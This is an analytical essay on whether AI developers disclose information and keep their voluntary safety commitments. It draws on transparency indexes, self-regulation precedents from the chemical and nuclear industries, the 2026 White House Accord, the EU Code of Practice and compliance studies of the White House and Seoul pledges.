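*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first edition of an index that scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. It was meant to encourage disclosure as well as measure it. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and give the company a point for each question that its disclosures answer well enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern inputs such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

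Two members of the team score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company can then contest its draft score or add information, which raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average. The December 2025 edition is the newest, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as the latest in mid-October 2026.

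| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method explain part of both swings. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to write their own reports and let them include facts they had never published. This request led companies to disclose more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies released new information on 16.6 questions on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

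In 2025 the team made the test harder. It wrote 55 new questions, left 9 unchanged and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained. The share of approached companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the team searched for their disclosures itself.

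Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, although both companies wrote reports in both years. Amazon faced the same new questions but lost only 2 points, while IBM and Writer improved. Harder questions may have hurt some companies more than others, but they probably don't explain all of Meta's fall. Disclosure has therefore probably fallen at some of the large developers since 2024, but the averages can't show by how much.

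Companies are far more open about some subjects than others. The 2025 averages for selected groups of questions were:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for products and customers | 75% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| The model's capabilities | 40% |
| The model's risks | 32% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
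| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |

Complete unravelling hasn't happened. The theory that disclosure is costly fits these figures much better, since companies publish usage rules that customers need anyway and hide data that could help rivals or people suing them. But costs that all companies share can't fully explain the figures, because IBM answered every question about inputs while Midjourney and Mistral answered none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much depends on how highly a company's management values transparency.

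Disclosure may also hurt some companies more than others. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and its rivals at the frontier probably have little to learn from that figure. Developers of the models that outsiders believe used the most computing power publish the least about how much they used.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, rank in the middle, from fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. In the unravelling argument, by contrast, every extra point of proven quality earns a reward, so a good developer never has reason to settle for the middle.

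The index counts what companies publish and doesn't rate how safe they are, so it can't test the argument's central prediction that the silent developers are the worse ones. A company can score higher by publishing an alarming result than by concealing a good one. A low score is therefore weak evidence of an unsafe model, particularly if the missing answers are about subjects such as training data, which a safe developer would also have reason to hide.

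### Choosing what to reveal

In the invented example, a developer that publishes reveals its true quality. Real developers can choose what to disclose, so they can publish a great deal without revealing what matters most. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that edition's high scores for capabilities and documentation by noting that these disclosures are less burdensome and make a model more appealing to customers. Safety disclosures show the same pattern. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked.

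A developer can mislead outsiders by publishing only its good results. Suppose it runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only the six that the model passes. An outsider who knows there were ten tests will assume that the model failed the other four, but one who doesn't know will see a perfect record and may trust the developer more than if it had published nothing. Checking the published results would not uncover the problem, because each of them is true.

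Selective disclosure can still be valuable. Anthropic publishes reports on misuse of its models that it has disrupted. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites several cases, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use such reports to spot similar threats, and rivals presumably learn little from them about how to build a better model. But the reports show Anthropic's successes and not how many abusers it missed, so they are poor evidence of how well its monitoring works overall. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have ties to an organisation that publishes disclosure recommendations, want companies to decide whom a report is for and to make their disclosures more comparable.

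A developer finds it harder to disclose only what flatters it when someone else has set the questions in advance, because readers can see which ones it skipped. The index has had this effect on at least one sensitive subject, the protection of model weights against theft. Most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing about this by the end of 2024, but in 2025 eight of the 13 companies described their measures. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures, and they believe that answers this detailed reduce security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google both answered this question, although they cite security as a reason for leaving others unanswered.

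## Restraint offered to head off or shape regulation

Customers who distrust a silent developer can take their business elsewhere, but they can't make it publish anything. Legislators can, and they can also force it to slow down. A developer that sees a law coming may prefer to restrain itself first, on its own terms. Economists speak of pre-emption when an industry offers enough voluntary restraint that a stricter law never passes. (American lawyers use the same word for a federal law that overrides state laws, which is a separate matter.)

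### The price of keeping a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat pre-emption as a kind of deterrence. Consumers would benefit from a law, but they have to organise and campaign to get it, which takes money and effort. If companies restrain themselves before a campaign starts, the law has less to add, and beyond a certain point campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The companies keep campaigners out of politics by giving them part of what they want, whereas a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

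In a hypothetical example, a law would impose 100 units of restraint on AI developers, each worth 1 to the public. A campaign for the law is sure to succeed but costs the public 40. If developers voluntarily offer 60 units, the law would add only 40 more, equal to the cost of the campaign, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. If the campaign costs 80, an offer of 20 is enough.

In the first case, the public ends up with 60 whether it campaigns or accepts the offer. The developers escape 40 units of restraint, so they get the entire gain from avoiding a fight.

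Real campaigns can fail. Suppose a campaign costs k and succeeds with probability p, and the developers keep up their voluntary restraint, v, even if the campaign fails. The public then expects to gain p × (100 − v) from campaigning. The developers need to bring this down to k, so the smallest sufficient offer is 100 − k/p, or nothing if that is negative.

| Cost of campaigning | Chance of success | Smallest sufficient offer |
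|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 60 |
| 40 | 80% | 50 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 40 | 40% | 0 |
| 80 | 100% | 20 |

Voluntary restraint therefore shrinks as the threat of law weakens, even if developers have already promised it. If an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and a campaign's chance of success falls from 80% to 50%, developers can cut their restraint from 50 units to 20 without provoking a campaign. They can also lower that chance themselves by lobbying. A developer that signs a pledge while lobbying against a bill is not necessarily being inconsistent, because both actions reduce the restraint it ends up with.

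Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in data on American industry. Firms cut their toxic releases in response to a greater threat of regulation, which they measured by the growth of conservation groups. But where more people join such groups, more customers and employees may also object to pollution, and firms may have been responding to them. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for a firm to cut pollution voluntarily, such as avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections. They also note that a firm may want to bring about a stricter standard because it would cost its rivals more, which is the opposite of pre-emption.

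The invented example also assumes that the public can count the units of restraint it receives and that the industry acts as one, but neither assumption held for the American chemical industry.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the programme began as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation".

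Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices but set no performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the association expelled none for falling short. This leniency was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may act together.

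*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the study compared them with the rest of the industry. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

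Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same branch, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they hesitate to say that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look worse than they were.

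The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole did fall by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' and officials' attention to non-members. If so, it protected its members from pressure that would have made them improve. In the terms of the invented example, an industry can promise 60 units, deliver 20 and still avoid a campaign if no outsider can measure the difference.

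These findings apply to the programme's first years. In the Duke Chronicle (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that operators took this seriously because one more accident anywhere might have led the government to close every nuclear plant in the country, since electricity can come from other fuels. The head of one utility told the others that each operator was "a hostage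 of every other licensee".

INPO's inspectors visit each site about every two years and grade it. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO's president then shows the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting, from the ones down to the fives. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". Ellis, a former head of INPO, says insurance rates also put pressure on operators.

At first INPO circulated its written reports throughout the industry to shame the worst performers. The chief executives, who controlled INPO, were nervous about what such reports might do to them, so its staff softened the language. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and according to Ellis its discussions with operators became more candid.

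Philadelphia Electric resisted longer than most. INPO repeatedly found serious faults in the management of the company's Peach Bottom plant, and a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive achieved little. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

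INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of an operator, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

Taylor and Wolak note that the United States had no major nuclear accident in the three decades after Three Mile Island, and that unplanned outages became rarer. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because all the operators belonged to it, leaving no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, which put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliability. The commission tightened its own oversight in the same years, though the Project on Government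 Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused it of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they have more reason to cheat. Regulators set the price of most nuclear power during INPO's early years, so an operator earned little extra by taking risks, and utilities had little to lose by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An accident at one developer might bring its rivals new business as well as new regulation. AI developers also have no federal regulator that can shut them down.

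### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Elon Musk signed for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

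1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
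4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but PYMNTS notes that it carries no penalties and doesn't oblige companies to publish their audit results. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could therefore be paid to approve controls that it helped a developer design. This gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards.

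The lack of a duty to publish may matter less than it seems, since INPO's confidential reports were the more candid ones. But INPO's staff saw the reports on every plant, graded all the plants on one scale and could go to the regulator. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and nobody has to tell the government or the other signatories what the auditor found.

The signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets this as a refusal to support legislation immediately, because the accord mentions codifying the measures only "over time".

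The pre-emption model predicts a small offer of restraint when the threat of law is weak. The threat from the White House was very weak. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the review of new frontier models because he disliked the text. Fortune quotes him saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The order he signed in June kept the reviews voluntary. State legislatures and Congress were a greater threat. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's measures.

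The Accord looks like a small offer. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so the second layer changed little for them, and the outside auditor and the board committee were probably the main additions. If the companies keep their word, the FRONTIER Act would add less than it would have without the Accord, and might be harder to pass.

But the Accord may have had little to do with pre-emption. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may sponsor voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition rules out stronger measures. On this view, the White House was never going to propose a law, so the companies had none to pre-empt. They may have signed mainly to please a president who buys their products and can make trouble for them. If signatories cited the Accord in Congress as a reason to reject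 the FRONTIER Act, that would be evidence for pre-emption.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials held a follow-up meeting with the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the Accord easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, though they can't yet judge the quality of the audit.

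The Accord improves on Responsible Care by including outside assessment from the beginning. But it shares two of the older programme's weaknesses: the companies write their own minimum standards, and antitrust law may limit what they can do together. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

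### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe the law came first. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks) since August 2025, but it describes many of them only in broad terms. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, with comments from developers, academics and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers should write a safety framework, assess serious risks before release and report serious incidents.

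Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would concentrate on whether they keep to the code. It may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

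OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright.

Much of what signatories do under the code is compliance, because the Act would require it anyway. Signing involves self-restraint only where the code goes beyond the Act, as Meta said it does. The motive also differs from pre-emption, because developers could no longer prevent the law but could influence what it would mean in practice by commenting on drafts of the code. A year later Meta signed the White House Accord, which has no copyright rules and is not enforced by fines. That fits the idea that companies are more willing to sign less burdensome commitments,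 though one company's choices are weak evidence.

### Why developers ask for binding rules

Some developers ask for laws instead of trying to avoid them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the United States regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three dangers grow faster. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Before this proposal, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency, and had supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The reason Amodei gives is that earlier rules would probably have missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form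 they would take.

Developers have also fought binding rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, has given his own money to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict state AI laws.

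A developer may ask for a law simply because it would also bind its rivals. In the two-developer game with an accident loss of 100, a law that made both developers careful would raise each one's expected earnings from 35 to 50, so even a selfish developer should support it. In 2026, OpenAI's spokesperson similarly called for rules that applied to the whole industry.

Critics suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. A small developer that earns $15 million a year in profit would have to close. If its customers then bring a large developer an extra $30 million a year in profit, the large developer gains $10 million a year after paying for its own audits.

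The people who run these companies may also be afraid of what they are building. Anthropic has given up revenue for safety reasons, for instance by holding back its Mythos model, which makes sincere concern more believable. But a reputation for caution also helps the company recruit, so these sacrifices don't prove that the concern is sincere. One executive can also hold all three motives at once.

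The details of what a developer lobbies for are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. A company that wants to burden small rivals can be expected to oppose exemptions for them and favour equal costs for firms of every size. Amodei's proposal would instead exempt developers below the computing threshold. But the rules would still apply to a small company that grew past the threshold, and the government's power to reverse a release would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, because nobody can recall those models once people have downloaded them.

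A wish for equal rules is harder to distinguish from sincere concern, because both lead a developer to support a law that covers all its serious rivals. But a developer that only wants equal terms would oppose a law that burdened it more than its rivals or left out a strong competitor abroad, while one that fears the technology might still accept it. A company that praises a bill in public but privately asks legislators to remove its penalties is unlikely to be very worried about the danger.

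Amodei's proposal contains a possible test of this kind. He describes a power to block deployment and does not say that it would cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, which it can do without releasing anything. A bill that also restricted internal use would directly threaten that plan, so Anthropic's response to it would be more informative than its support for rules on release.

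## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have made enough public promises for researchers to compare some of them with the developers' later conduct, which is better evidence of their intentions than the promises themselves. Most of the largest developers have done at least part of what they promised, but outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly they did it or whether they would have done it without promising.

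### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, counting only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024.

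Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. Companies promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without specifying what that requires.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract of Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments were:

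| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
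| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The detailed tables in the longer version by Wang and colleagues give a different average, 23%, because they award full marks to Palantir, a data-analysis company that the abstract counts among the 11. This inconsistency probably also explains the overall average of 53% in the paper's results section.

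The highest figure in the table, for marking AI-generated audio and images, overstates how well companies kept that commitment because those that make no audio or image models received full scores. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did well where keeping a commitment also helped sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. But only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

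### What a zero can mean

A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full, say nothing about them and score zero on all seven. Suppose one company stores its weights on isolated machines that only five people can access, while another leaves them on a shared server. If neither publishes anything about its security, Wang and colleagues would have to give both zero.

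Some companies could also argue that the commitments didn't apply to them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, whether or not the commitments covered it. They also concede that the promise to protect weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

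Earning a point doesn't show that a company did much, because Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even where the company also did something that contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, relied on interviews and press reports as well as company documents. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that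 make a model ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so loosely that even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders. OpenAI may have widened its reward scheme in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have scored it more leniently than Stein-Perlman did.

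Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how well a company carried out a commitment. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming too, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger that the White House text mentions. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous cyber-attack abilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying.

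Companies judge themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues do. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted a reward scheme for reporting flaws toward its commitments without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues prefer Anthropic's practice of listing each commitment on a web page beside what it has done to meet it. They don't endorse every claim on the page, but it shows readers which action is supposed to fulfil which promise.

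### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They came from more countries than the White House signatories and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

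A deadline makes a promise much easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, and Naver published one the following month. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but took about six. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

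The institute lists the published frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, though for Anthropic it relies on the company's own word. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Several developers have weakened their frameworks after publishing them.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a dispute over another part of the Seoul text, which asks signatories to be open about how they assess risks and how they involve outsiders. Google made the model, which it labelled experimental, available to the public without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report later still. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its commitments.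 Google said it was honouring them.

The critics have the better case on the purpose of the commitment, because information about a model's risks is most useful before people start using it, and calling a release experimental does not protect them. But the wording of the Seoul commitments supports Google. They set a date for publishing a framework but none for publishing the results of tests on a particular model, and they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information. Although Google published late, it is hard to prove that it broke a promise.

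### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their work. Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised in Washington and Seoul.

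Outsiders know little about how well the signatories have kept these commitments, and nobody appears to have scored compliance with each one, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute offers some indirect evidence. It found that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a full safety framework, and it gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai failing grades for risk assessment. It also found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.ai built some safety research into its products and had useful procedures for responding to incidents.

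DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so their missing frameworks don't prove that they broke a promise. Good conduct by a Chinese developer may also reflect legal obligation rather than voluntary restraint, because binding rules in China cover some of the same practices. The institute says the three companies' ratings largely reflect this regulatory environment, not their own leadership.

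### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (readiness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

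The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, but could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

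No company received an A in any area. Existential safety was the weakest, with no grade above D+. The overall grades appear here beside what each company had signed or published:

| Company | Overall grade | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed | Published | Signed |
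| Meta | D+ | Signed | Published | Refused |
| Z.ai | D− | Signed | None | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Not signed | None | No public position |
| xAI | F | Signed | Published | Signed one chapter |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | None | No public position |
| Mistral | F | Signed | None | Signed |

Whether a company signed is a poor predictor of its grade. Mistral signed both documents and came last, while Meta refused to sign the European code and came fourth. Publishing a framework is a somewhat better predictor, since the four highest-ranked companies have all done so, but xAI has too and it failed. The comparison is slightly circular, because companies earn credit in the index for signing and publishing.

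The institute admits it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that just publishes little. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. For the first time, xAI didn't, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may be due to its silence rather than a change in its conduct.

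Mistral has a different complaint. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports the company's view that the index doesn't suit its way of developing open-weight models. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. But it doesn't account for Mistral's lack of a safety framework, since Meta published one while it was still releasing open-weight models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting an answer.

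The institute also has its own opinions about what companies should do. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed the institute's open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A developer could reasonably disagree with the letter and still test its models carefully. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they probably have little effect on the ranking.

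The grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it has kept its promises, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development.

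### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", research into how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this effort, a specific figure that ought to make the promise easier to check.

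The words "to date" matter a great deal because AI developers' computing power grows quickly. For example, a hypothetical company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, then uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, or 1,500 in total. Taken literally, the promise gives safety research 20 units over the whole period, or 1.3% of the total. A reader who remembers only "20% for safety" would expect 300 units, 15 times as much.

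Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. People who have lost an argument over resources may exaggerate how badly they were treated, but Leike made part of the complaint under his own name.

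That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and had always meant this to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the new team and the computing power together. It also changes what the percentage refers to. It leaves out "to date", which makes the promise sound larger, but it counts all safety work, which makes the promise much easier to keep. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 would count as safety work under the company's interpretation, although it isn't research into controlling superhuman AI.

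If the promise was to the team, the reports strongly suggest that OpenAI was not keeping it by May 2024. If it was about safety work in general, outsiders can't judge, because OpenAI didn't say in its answer how it divided up its computing power. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could still provide the full amount, though not to the team it set up to use it.

### Whether a promise changed anything

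Even a complete record of kept promises would not show whether the promises changed what developers did, or whether those changes made anyone safer. Suppose one company promises to spend $5 million on safety testing and does so, but would have spent that much anyway. Another promises $20 million and spends only $8 million, but would have spent $3 million without the promise. A compliance score would rank the first company higher, although only the second company's promise increased spending, by $5 million.

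Extra spending also does not necessarily reduce risk. The second company would be no safer than before if it spent its additional $5 million on repeating tests that its models already passed. If it used the money to find and fix one serious fault, the promise would have been worth making even though the company broke it.

Several real commitments look different when one considers these points separately:

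| Commitment | Did companies keep it? | Would they have acted anyway? | Did it reduce risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | All 16 did | Almost certainly, because it attracts customers | Probably very little |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Half showed some evidence | Partly, since many software companies have such schemes | Perhaps, if the scheme covers the model itself |
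| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Most large developers did, some late | Three already had; several others probably not by that date | Only if they follow it |
| Give 20% of computing power to alignment research (OpenAI) | Disputed | Probably in part | Unknown |

The Seoul commitments offer the best evidence that a promise changed behaviour. Five companies published frameworks within days of the deadline, and it is unlikely that all five had planned those dates anyway. They might have eventually published without the promise, since the EU was preparing similar requirements, but the deadline very likely affected at least the timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide weaker evidence because they had written their frameworks before they signed.

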